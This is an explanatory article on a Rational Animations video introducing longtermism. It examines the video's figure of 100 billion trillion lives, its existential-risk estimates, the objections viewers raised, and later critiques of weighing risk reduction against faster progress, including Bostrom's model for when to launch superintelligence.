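# Rational Animations' video "Longtermism: An Idea That Could Save 100 Billion Trillion Lives"

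## What the video says and who made it

"Longtermism: An Idea That Could Save 100 Billion Trillion Lives" is a short animated video on the YouTube channel Rational Animations. It introduces a general audience to longtermism, the view that one of the key moral priorities of our time is to influence the long-term future for the better. Robert Miles, who has his own YouTube channel about AI safety, reads the narration. The script is a little over 900 words and takes six or seven minutes to read aloud. Most of it follows philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development" (2003).

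The video was out by 21 June 2021, when its author posted the script on the EA Forum with a link to the finished animation. The EA Forum is the main online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, came out over a year later, in August 2022. Rational Animations made a separate video for the book's launch, with a new script and different arguments.

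### The makers and their first grant

The channel belongs to a scriptwriter who goes by "Writer" on the forums and Writer's girlfriend, who does the animation and graphics. They started it in February 2021, according to *Introducing Rational Animations*, a post from 30 May of that year (Writer, 2021). They wanted to introduce a broader public to effective altruism and to "rationality", the interests of a community around the website LessWrong whose members study how people reason badly and how they might reason better.

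Their first three animated videos covered Bitcoin, the halo effect (the tendency to let one good trait, such as looks, colour one's view of a whole person) and the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long a task will take). Writer narrated these and regarded them as trials. The channel still carried some much older videos, several about the game Minecraft, and most of its audience at that point had come through these older videos. In one, Writer, then 17, built a working artificial neuron from the game's circuitry. The May post announced a video on a rationality topic for 1 June, to be followed by one on a topic from effective altruism. The longtermism video followed three weeks later.

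By then the couple had received $30,000 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists the April 2021 grant as one of 26 in a round worth $1,221,178. According to Writer, the money went towards equipment for the animator, six months of salary and a new narrator, and might also pay for advertising.

Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, argued largely by comparison with Miles. He thought Miles's channel did a lot of good by introducing some viewers to AI safety, giving a sixth hour of material to others who had already taken in five, and making recent research easier to follow for people already engaged with the field. He considered the videos on Rational Animations "nowhere near as well-made", but backed the couple because they seemed dedicated, understood the ideas and had a contact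 who might advise them on how to succeed on YouTube. They also seemed keen on feedback, which made him worry less that they would put out something harmful.

Shlegeris gave no figure for the pair's chances, but he thought the channel would most likely never produce much strong content. Even then, he reasoned, they would have learned to make videos, a skill other projects in the movement could use. If they applied for more money, he planned to judge them mostly on the quality of the work, not on views or subscribers. He had used Miles's channel as a standard of comparison, and two months later Miles was their narrator.

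### The script, step by step

Miles starts by saying that science and human well-being have advanced for centuries. If this continues, people may one day live around countless stars and create trillions upon trillions of worthwhile lives. What people do now could affect that future and the lives in it. Miles calls the ethical implications profound.

He then turns to *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves. In the script's simplified wording, strong longtermism is the thesis that in a wide class of decisions, the best action is the one with the most positive effects on the far future. Miles presents this as following from the number of lives the far future contains. The script doesn't separately define "longtermism", the word used in the video's title.

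If the thesis is right, people need to know which actions have the best effects on the far future. Miles refers viewers to the paper for the full range of answers and discusses two candidates from Bostrom: spreading into space sooner, and reducing the risk that humanity perishes or fails before it gets there.

Both depend on how much there is to gain, so the script turns to a number. Bostrom supposes that an average star could sustain 10 billion people. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to hold about 10 trillion stars. The product is

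10 billion people per star × 10 trillion stars = 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 10²³ people,

or 100 billion trillion, the figure in the title. On screen a 1 appears with a lengthening row of zeros behind it. Miles adds that these people would live far better than people do today, thanks to better technology, and he calls the assumptions somewhat conservative, since the Earth alone already has almost 8 billion inhabitants. An earlier draft also brought in emulations, human minds running on computers, but Writer cut them. Miles grants that some viewers will doubt that humanity can expand so far and leaves the matter for another video. He adds that the argument does not need the expansion to be certain.

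The video next covers the value lost when humanity settles the universe later than it could have. Bostrom calls this astronomical waste, and the subtitle of his paper describes it as an opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by not taking a better alternative. Miles cites Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay loses 100 trillion human lives, and concludes that anyone who brings the expansion forward by a second saves that many. An animated graph plots value, such as the number of human lives, against time as a rising line. Earlier discoveries shift the line to the left, and the area between the old and new lines is the value gained.

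Miles then warns that speeding up technology is far from the most useful thing to work on. An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. Such an event would cancel all the value still to come, perhaps billions of years of it, while faster science brings the future forward by years or decades at most, so lowering existential risk is many orders of magnitude more valuable than speeding up technology. Citing Bostrom, Miles says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point has the same expected value as technology arriving 10 million years earlier.

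He now has to explain "expected value". To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

where each *v* is the value of an outcome and each *p* its probability. The script's example is a 16% probability of human extinction, which Miles attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord, in wording that Writer soon had to correct. The expected loss is then 0.16 times the number of future lives. Miles does not finish the sum. With the number in the title it comes to 1.6 × 10²², or 16 billion trillion lives. He applies the same rule to faster technology and to malaria nets in Africa, since no intervention is certain to work. The rule also explains his earlier remark that the expansion need not be certain: a future that is merely possible still counts, at a discount.

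So far the script has relied on what philosophers call the total view, although Miles never uses the name. On this view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so adding good lives improves it. That is why Miles can treat people who are never born as lives lost.

The script closes with an alternative that Bostrom also considers, the person-affecting view. This is a family of views on which what matters is the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating extra happy people is not a gain in itself. People who hold this view therefore have no reason to count the 10²³ lives. Miles explains that they would still value the chance that people alive today, or in the relatively near future, will benefit from a technological transformation that could give them vastly better and almost unlimited lives. Lower existential risk raises that chance because people have to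 survive until the technology arrives, and faster progress raises it because more of them will still be alive when it does. Miles concludes that, on this view, the two have more or less the same impact and people should balance them.

### Strong longtermism in the script and in the paper

Greaves and MacAskill changed their paper's central definition over the several years they worked on it. In the 2019 version, they proposed that, in a wide class of decision situations, the best option is one of a fairly small group whose effects on the very long-run future look best at the time of choosing. Writer's wording clearly comes from this version, but simplifies it by replacing the small group with a single option. The script therefore rules out a case that the 2019 definition allows, in which the best action overall is only third best for the far future.

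The revised version of the paper appeared in the same month as the video. In it, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) distinguish axiological strong longtermism, a claim about the value of our options, from deontic strong longtermism, a claim about what we ought to do. Thornley makes the same distinction in *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper. Writer's phrase "the best action to take" covers both claims.

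The thesis about value consists of two claims about "the most important decision situations facing agents today". The first is that every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and the second is that every such option brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. Whether an option is "near-best" depends on its benefit as a proportion of the greatest benefit available. If the best option would do 100 units of good, one that does 95 would presumably qualify and one that does 10 would not. The far future begins surprisingly long after the decision, and Greaves and MacAskill give 100 years as an example.

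This is narrower than the script's "wide class" of decisions. The authors argue for only three cases: a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes, an individual deciding the same, and an individual choosing a career. They consider these the most important decisions people face, so they think the thesis stands even if it fails for all other decisions. The thesis also evaluates options by their prospects, given the information available when someone chooses, however things turn out, whereas the script's definition refers to the action that "has" the best effects.

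The larger difference is in the argument for the thesis. Miles bases it on the number of future lives. Greaves and MacAskill need that number too, but they spend a further section arguing that people today can influence the far future, because otherwise its size would give nobody a reason to act. They compare spending on the far future with spending on insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000 on average, or 0.025 lives per $100. Strong longtermism requires that the same $100 could do many times more expected good in the far future. With 10²³ lives at stake, $100 would match the nets if it lowered the chance of losing all of those lives by 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵. This calculation assumes expected value and the total view. Greaves and MacAskill assume both at first and later argue that their case holds without them, though they allow that it may depend on how one treats very small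 probabilities.

Writer had worked from the older text, and the video's description linked to it. JKM (2021) posted about the revision on the EA Forum, in *The case for strong longtermism*, about two hours after the script went up. A reader pointed out the outdated link and Writer replaced it. The posted script still cites section 3 of the paper for the ways of influencing the far future. In the 2019 version, that section lists them, starting with "Speeding up progress". In the revised version, section 3 is about the size of the future, the ways of influencing it are in section 4, and speeding up progress no longer has its own heading.

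## The number in the title: 100 billion trillion lives

Bostrom (2003) writes in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster "could contain" 10²³ biological humans. This is the number of people who could be alive there at the same time. The number who would ever live there is much larger. If the supercluster stayed full for a billion years and each person lived for a century, the total would be 10²³ × 10⁷ = 10³⁰ lives.

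The title's figure of 10²³ lives corresponds to what humanity would gain by filling the whole supercluster a century sooner. Settling it only a second earlier would add far fewer lives, and averting an otherwise certain extinction would add far more.

That gives the cost of delay. A century has about 3.16 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs

10²³ lives ÷ (3.16 × 10⁹ seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³ lives per second,

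or 32 trillion. Miles says 100 trillion and attributes the figure to Bostrom, but the text on Bostrom's website has "over 10¹³" and, a few lines later, "over ten trillion". The difference is probably a matter of rounding. On a scale of powers of ten, 3.2 × 10¹³ lies almost exactly halfway between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, so one can round it down to a safe lower limit or up to 100 trillion. The video's figure is about three times too high, which does little harm to an argument that, as Bostrom remarks, needs only the fact that the numbers are huge.

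Bostrom has a much larger estimate for people whose minds run on computers. He assumes that a planet-sized computing structure could draw enough power from a star to perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer:

10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds per star

10²⁵ × 10¹³ stars = 10³⁸ minds

Here, each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ lives. He also mentions a figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which another author derived from the rate at which entropy increases, but sets it aside because it assumes that people could use all of the lost entropy. The biological figure is for readers who don't want to assume that a person can exist on a computer. Writer cut emulations from the script, which left the most cautious of the three estimates.

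### Later estimates

Later estimates mostly count all future lives, so they can't be compared directly with 10²³. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021), a working draft from the month before the video, multiplies how long humanity might last by the number of lives per century for each of several possible futures. If people never leave the Earth, 11 billion lives per century for a million years come to about 10¹⁴. For the larger futures, Newberry has to guess at durations of billions or trillions of years. The draft also reports the totals from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which allows only a billion lives per star per century but covers far more stars.

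| Estimate | Region | What it counts | Biological people | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Virgo Supercluster | alive at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| *Superintelligence*, as reported by Newberry | everything within physical reach | all future lives | 10³⁵ | 10⁵⁸ |
| Newberry | Earth | all future lives | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Newberry | Solar System | all future lives | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Newberry | Milky Way | all future lives | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
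| Newberry | everything within physical reach | all future lives | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

Most of these figures are for lives that could exist. Newberry also estimates how many lives to expect, weighting each future by its probability, and arrives at about 10³⁰. Even a sceptic who gives humanity only one chance in 10,000 of filling the Solar System, and no chance of going further, should still expect 10²⁷ ÷ 10⁴ = 10²³ biological lives. That happens to be the number in the video's title, though here it is a total over all time.

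### Could people settle the supercluster?

Miles puts off the question of whether humanity can expand so far, which includes whether an average star could support 10 billion people. He thinks it could because the Earth already has almost 8 billion, but that reasoning doesn't apply to stars without a planet like the Earth. A better reason is that the Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth. Newberry estimates from this that the Solar System could support 2 × 10¹⁹ people, many of them in artificial habitats away from any planet. Many stars are much dimmer than the Sun, but by the same calculation a star with a thousandth of the Sun's output could support two million times as many people as Bostrom assumes.

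Distance is the harder part, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate and carrying apart galaxies that gravity does not hold together. The Milky Way's Local Group, a few dozen galaxies, will stay together, but the supercluster as a whole will not. *Action Dynamics of the Local Supercluster* (2017) reconstructs the past paths of nearby galaxies and concludes that everything within about 40 million light years of the Virgo Cluster, the dominant cluster in the region, will eventually fall into it. The Local Group is about 12 million light years too far out. In *SLOW IV* (2024), Seidel, Dolag and colleagues simulated the nearby universe 119 billion years into the future. The simulation contained no exact counterpart of the Local Group, so they tried two plausible positions for it, and both lay outside the region that collapses onto the Virgo Cluster.

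The Milky Way will therefore drift away from most of the supercluster, but spacecraft would have plenty of time to get there first. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving the Earth today could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, the farthest of them now 16.5 billion light years away. The limit shrinks in proportion to speed, so a spacecraft that kept up 2% of the speed of light could reach galaxies now 330 million light years away, well beyond the Virgo Cluster at about 52 million. Such a craft could leave the Local Group at any time in the next 80 billion years or so, and light could leave at any time in the next 150 billion or so. These limits assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, and Ord notes some evidence against the model.

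At a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to the Virgo Cluster would take more than 500 million years. The craft would have to last for millions of years between galaxies and still be able to slow down and found a settlement, which Ord thinks would be "particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans". This is a problem for the video's estimate, which is cautious because it counts only flesh-and-blood humans. Perhaps machines could travel ahead and raise people on arrival, but then the estimate would depend on some of the speculative technology it was meant to avoid.

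By Newberry's figures, the Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars, and the Andromeda galaxy, which will collide with it in about 4.5 billion years, has roughly a trillion. If nobody ever leaves the Local Group, these two galaxies could still hold about 10²² people at 10 billion per star, a tenth of the number in the title. That reduction would barely affect the argument, which depends much more on whether people can settle other stars at all.

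Another civilisation may also have settled them first. Bostrom acknowledges that the supercluster is only a small part of what people might reach, but says that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have taken parts of it before humans arrive. The estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives in *How big is the cosmic endowment* assumes that there are no other civilisations in the observable universe.

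### The one-in-six estimate

Applying Miles's 16% to the number in the title gave an expected loss of 1.6 × 10²² lives, but this treats the number of people alive at one time as the total who would ever live. With 10³⁰ lives over a billion years, the expected loss is 1.6 × 10²⁹. The calculation also assumes that humanity will expand unless it dies out first, although Miles acknowledges that expansion isn't guaranteed. A viewer who thinks a surviving humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the supercluster would also multiply by 0.001, which gives 1.6 × 10²⁶.

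Readers on the EA Forum found two mistakes in how the video used the 16% figure. One pointed out that Ord's estimate of one in six is for this century, whereas Miles gives no period. Writer added a clarification to the video's description, but it still referred to human extinction. Another reader explained that Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe, which also includes an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia, and suggested new wording. Writer copied it into the description, with links to explanations of the term. The new wording put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at around one in six, and added that Ord's estimate might be lower for extinction alone and was higher for all time. The posted script still has the original sentence.

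The missing period makes the expected loss in the example too small. According to Newberry, Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, that the chance of existential catastrophe is about 17% over the next century and about 50% over the long term. The 50% figure gives an expected loss about three times as large as Miles's 16% does. Calling the catastrophe "extinction" matters less, because a collapse without recovery would also prevent nearly all the later lives. But a permanent dystopia might have an enormous population living badly, and counting lives would not measure that harm.

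Other estimates vary widely. Newberry cites a median of 19% for human extinction before 2100, from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and a median of 1% from the forecasting site Metaculus. Using 1% instead of 16% divides the expected loss by 16, but with the number in the title, the loss is still 10²¹ lives.

### Tiny probabilities and huge values

Some people distrust the argument because the future is so large that even a very small probability can yield a huge expected value. If 10²³ lives are at stake, one chance in 10²⁰ of saving them all has an expected value of 1,000 lives. Someone who simply maximises expected value should prefer that chance to saving 999 people for certain. Philosophers call a theory that accepts such trades fanatical. One EA Forum reader, who liked the video, said some people would rather introductions to longtermism didn't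 start with astronomical waste, mainly because it suggests this kind of reasoning. The reader didn't think the video had really used that reasoning.

That seems right for the risk itself. One in six is the chance of rolling a particular number on a die, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. If the chance of catastrophe this century is anywhere near that, it deserves attention even from someone who ignores very small probabilities.

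However, the chance that a given person prevents a catastrophe is far smaller than the one-in-six chance that it happens. In the earlier comparison with bed nets, $100 had to lower the risk by only 2.5 × 10⁻²⁵. A large international effort might reduce the risk by a whole percentage point, but a viewer deciding what to do with $100 has to rely on something much closer to the kind of calculation that people distrust, which multiplies a tiny probability by a huge payoff. Bostrom also relies on this kind of calculation when he argues that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens.

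### Lives that never begin

The main complaint on LessWrong, where Writer also posted the script, was about the words "lost" and "saved". One reader thought it "rhetorically sneaky" to extend the feelings these words evoke to lives that never happen, and asked whether people should mourn the millions of lives lost to vasectomy. A person who dies has lost something, but when someone is never conceived, there is no one to lose anything. The philosopher Émile Torres made the same objection in the magazine *Aeon* later in 2021, and argued that comparing vast numbers of possible people with those who exist makes present suffering look trivial.

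The objection applies more to the video's wording than to the paper's. Bostrom generally writes of "potential" lives, and he describes the benefit of settling space sooner as bringing about lives "that would not otherwise have existed". He also says that the argument assumes a concern for total well-being. The video's script drops the word "potential" and turns bringing about lives into saving them. An extinction would end lives in the ordinary sense too, but only those of the 8 billion or so people alive at the time, a tiny share of 10²³.

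A defender of the total view can keep the argument without the word "saved" by claiming that a future with many good lives is better than an empty one, even though the empty one wrongs nobody. Most people give some weight to lives that haven't begun, since they think it's bad to create a child who would only suffer. The defender says that if a terrible life counts against creating someone, a wonderful life should count in favour. Many people reject this symmetry and think there is a reason not to create miserable people but no matching reason to create happy ones.

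Bostrom adds that one needn't be a utilitarian to regard the delay as a great loss. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty could agree, if these goods add up across people and don't count for less because they lie in the future. Even those conditions can be loosened somewhat.

The total view has a well-known cost, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. If enough extra people can make up for any fall in the quality of life, then for any population of very happy people there is a better, much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. Let 10 billion people on Earth have a well-being of 100 each, and let 10²³ people spread across the supercluster have 0.001 each:

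10¹⁰ × 100 = 10¹²

10²³ × 0.001 = 10²⁰

The second population comes out 100 million times better than the first. Miles doesn't describe a population like this, because he assumes that future people will live far better than people do today. But his rule for counting lives also ranks the second population above the first.

The conclusion is hard to dismiss as simply false, because a short series of plausible steps leads to it. The first step adds another 10 billion people at 20 to the 10 billion at 100. The new people have lives worth living and take nothing from the first group, so adding them doesn't seem to make things worse. The second step changes the world so that all 20 billion have 70. This raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality, so it seems an improvement. The world of 20 billion people at 70 therefore appears to be at least as good as the original. Repeating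 the two steps often enough results in an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

Another LessWrong reader raised this puzzle, known as the mere addition paradox, in response to the script. The reader was inclined to reject the first step, that a universe with more worthwhile lives is better, and to care more about a high quality of life than about the number of people. The reader then asked why, on that view, the population shouldn't be just one person. The reader thought there were good reasons to stop short of that, but didn't say what they were.

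## Reducing risk or speeding up progress

The video's comparison between one percentage point of existential risk and 10 million years of progress comes from a single sentence by Bostrom. He doesn't show the calculation, but his previous sentence contains the fact needed to do it, that galaxies last for billions of years.

### Where the 10 million years come from

Suppose that a settled civilisation lasts a billion years and produces the same value, *v*, in each of them. Its total value is 10⁹ × *v*. One more percentage point of probability that it comes about adds

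0.01 × 10⁹ × *v* = 10⁷ × *v*,

which is the value of 10 million years. A delay of 10 million years costs about the same, provided that the civilisation still ends on the same date. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore accept a delay of up to 10 million years in return for that percentage point. Bostrom writes "over 10 million years", presumably because galaxies last for several billion.

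He is talking about accepting a delay. Miles instead has the technology arrive earlier. The arithmetic works, but this could never happen, because if people would otherwise settle the stars in a few thousand years, nobody can make that happen 10 million years sooner.

The result depends heavily on the lifespan. A typical species lasts about a million years, and if civilisation lasts that long, the percentage point is worth

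0.01 × 10⁶ = 10,000 years.

This is a thousandth of the video's figure but still far more than the decades by which anyone might speed up progress. A percentage point of risk reduction would be worth only one decade of faster progress if the lifespan were about 1,000 years.

One viewer on the EA Forum had to pause the video to work out where the 10 million years came from. The viewer guessed that Bostrom was assuming a civilisation that lasts a billion years and reaches its full size in far less than 10 million, and didn't think either assumption could be taken for granted. The script mentions "billions of years of lost value" shortly before, but doesn't connect it to the figure. The viewer later looked at the paper and found Bostrom's sentence intuitive, because the remark about galaxies comes just before it.

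The assumption about rapid growth is false for the Virgo Supercluster, which is far too large to settle in 10 million years, but this makes little difference. If value rises evenly for 500 million years and then stays level for another 500 million, its average is three quarters of the final level, and the percentage point is worth 7.5 million years at that level.

The calculation also assumes the total view, gives distant years the same weight as near ones and treats a catastrophe as leaving nothing of value. Two further assumptions matter more, namely that the date of settlement doesn't affect when civilisation ends and that, once people get through the present danger, nothing else cuts the billion years short.

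### Shifting the curve to the left

The video illustrates faster progress with a graph in which a rising line moves to the left. This graph also relies on the fixed end date. The narrator doesn't say what happens where the line ends.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses a similar curve and gives it an end. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. If the end date is fixed, bringing all progress forward by a year removes one year at today's level and adds one at the final level:

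gain ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × years gained.

If the end also comes a year sooner, nothing replaces the year at today's level:

gain ≈ −(present value per year) × years gained.

Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today and 1,000 a year at the end. Advancing progress by one year then gains 999 units if the end date is fixed, and loses 1 unit if the end also comes a year earlier. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

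Faster progress doesn't change when humanity ends if the cause is the Sun burning out or an asteroid, but it brings the end forward if people destroy themselves with a technology that arrives sooner as a result. Ord doesn't say which is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He also allows that advancing progress by a year might skip a year's worth of risk, which could make it worthwhile after all.

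Bostrom's case is of the first kind. Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses it, so the later people reach them, the less is left. The graph shows this correctly, but it may be wrong about the catastrophes that Miles turns to next if they come from technology that people would have invented later without the effort to speed up progress.

Even if civilisation's end date is fixed, Ord's analysis supports the video's ranking of reducing risk above speeding up progress. Bringing progress forward by a year adds one year at the final level, however long civilisation lasts, while the value of avoiding a catastrophe grows with the length of the future. In his example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. If the future is a billion years at a steady high level, that increase is worth as much as bringing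 progress forward by 12.5 million years.

If humanity has a million years ahead, advancing everything by one year is worth about as much as improving the chance of survival by one in a million. Ord thinks improving the chance of survival by that much is far easier to achieve, since a one-year advance might take something like the combined effort of everyone alive for a year. Real progress doesn't advance everything equally, though, and some of it lowers risk, such as better defences against pandemics. Ord thinks work on progress would need side effects like these to do more long-term good than work on existential risk.

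Another viewer was sorry that the video left out "trajectory change", which means making the long-term future better in ways other than preventing a catastrophe. One example, which Ord calls an enhancement, is making every future moment 1% better. This is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by 1% of its present level. It is hard to find an improvement that nobody would make later anyway. The best candidates are improvements to humanity's values made before some event fixes those values permanently.

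### Risk in every later century

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument. His main objection is that existential risk recurs. Surviving this century doesn't secure a billion years, because people must also survive every later century. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 80 million of lasting 10,000.

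Thorstad takes his example from a later paper by Bostrom, in which lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. That figure assumes a future of a billion years on Earth. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity must keep the risk below about two in a million in every century, roughly 100,000 times lower than common estimates for this century. The seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires an enormous fall in the risk per century, most of which people not yet born would have to achieve.

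His method also works for the video's percentage point. If every later century carries the same risk, *r*, a humanity that survives this century can expect a future of 100/*r* years, counting this century. One percentage point less risk now is worth a hundredth of that:

| Risk in each later century | Expected future if humanity survives this century | Worth of one percentage point less risk this century |
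|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 600 years | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion years | 10 million years |

Only the last row gives the video's figure. In the first row, a few years of faster progress would be worth about as much as the percentage point, so the gap of "many orders of magnitude" disappears. This is awkward for the script, which uses Ord's estimate of about one in six to illustrate what is at stake. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that such pessimism generally weakens the case for reducing risk, because people who survive one danger soon face another.

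A related objection concerns work on a single threat. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by a relative 1%, and their most favourable estimate was $0.125 to $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad redoes the calculation, assuming that total risk is 20% per century and that the money reduces biological risk only in this century, and gets $250 to $1,000. He puts good global health charities at about $100. If total risk is 1% per century, the biosecurity spending costs $50 or less per year of life, which again makes it more cost-effective than the charities.

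He also doubts that people would fill the available space. Women have about 2.3 children on average, down from over five in 1965, and a population shrinks if the average stays below two. Demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. This would undermine the figure of 10²³ people in the video's title, but the calculation extrapolates from present family choices over many centuries, and Thorstad himself urges some caution about it.

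His more optimistic example assumes that people do spread through space. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, they expand at a tenth of the speed of light, and reducing existential risk beats global health spending if later risk stays below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad instead lets each colony grow for 1,000 years before it sends out settlers, which lowers that limit to about 0.15%.

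The usual reply is that the present is an unusually dangerous period, a "time of perils". On this view, people have recently become able to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned how to prevent it, and if they survive the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. Settling other stars might help, since a disaster in one place would be less likely to kill everyone. If risk is high now and will be low later, reducing this century's risk by a percentage point is extremely valuable.

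Thorstad regards this as a striking claim that needs much better support. He points out that each generation would have to take care for the sake of people it will never meet. If the present generation runs a one-in-ten risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

However, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that longtermists don't need to be confident that the risk will fall, because a modest probability is enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk drops to one in ten million per century, and otherwise it stays at one in six. Surviving this century then gives an expected future of about 10 million years, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 100,000 expected years. That is a hundredth of the video's figure, but still thousands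 of times more than a decade or two of faster progress. The two would be equal only if the chance of lasting safety were around one in a million. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an EA Forum post about Thorstad's work, also complains that academic critics give too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right.

Thorstad's objections therefore weaken the video's estimate more than its ranking of reducing risk above speeding up progress. The video's argument depends on lasting safety being a serious possibility, but the video never mentions this assumption.

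A time of perils also makes reducing risk harder to separate from speeding up progress. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that people become willing to spend more on safety as they get richer. Faster growth could then shorten the dangerous period and improve humanity's chances, even if it raised the risk at first.

### What people alive today stand to gain

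Miles ends by saying that on a person-affecting view, reducing risk and speeding up progress have more or less the same impact. Bostrom starts with the case in which nobody alive in 2003 will live to see space settled. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of those roughly 6 billion people. He considers this a disaster on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

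The balance changes if some of these people could live for an extremely long time. Researchers might learn to stop and reverse ageing, and technological forecasts are so unreliable that Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to put the chance of this happening in our time below about 1%. A 1% chance of living a billion years gives an expected 10 million years of life, compared with the 40 years that people could otherwise expect. This argument holds only if extra years and resources keep adding to a person's well-being. Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem to have dramatically higher well-being than many people with far less money, but thinks future technology may provide better ways to use wealth.

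Lower risk and faster progress each raise one factor in a person's chance of benefiting:

chance of benefiting = chance that humanity survives × chance of living long enough.

Raising either factor by a relative 1% raises the product by 1%, so in that sense the two aims are equally important. This doesn't determine how many years of progress a percentage point of risk is worth. If one in 40 people die each year, technology that arrives a year sooner raises the chance of living long enough by about 2.5%. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 16% to 15% raises the chance of survival from 84% to 85%, an increase of about 1.2%. That cut in risk is then worth roughly six months of faster progress, compared with 10 million years on the total view.

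A viewer fairly objected that the script ignores how tractable and neglected each goal is, meaning how much difference extra effort would make and how little others are already doing. Bostrom says that the two goals are equally important and that people must balance them, but that doesn't settle where the next dollar or hour would do more. Miles's "more or less the same" sounds like an answer to that question too. Many companies and governments already pay for faster technology because they profit from it, so extra work on safety could well achieve more.

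The script also says that "all the impact" would come from giving people extremely long lives. Another viewer pointed out that one can want 8 billion people not to die, or not to end up in a collapsed society or a dystopia. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point prevents 80 million deaths in expectation, even without life extension. Bostrom covers this in his first case, which Miles leaves out.

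A third viewer, who had a lot of sympathy for person-affecting views, was unhappy with how the video presented them, mainly because some versions also count people who don't exist yet. The script first includes people who "will come to exist", but then considers only benefits to people alive now or soon. Bostrom explains in a footnote why future people are left out. Almost anything that significantly affects the future also changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so no particular future person ends up better or worse off than they would have been. Someone who cares how well life goes for whoever exists later could reject that reasoning, and would then have another reason to prevent a lasting dystopia.

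### Bostrom's calculation for superintelligence

By the time of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that the person-affecting perspective favoured speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's summary. He puts numbers on the trade-off in a 2026 paper about when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

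Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching at once, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy when

(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40,

so when the risk is below about 97%. At exactly 97%, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years in expectation. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

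Launching now or never is an artificial choice, because people could wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the fuller model, the risk of failure starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, while people die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% of its level each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is 0.67 years, or eight months. After that, the deaths during a further wait cost more expected years than the extra safety gains. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for a range of cases:

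| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
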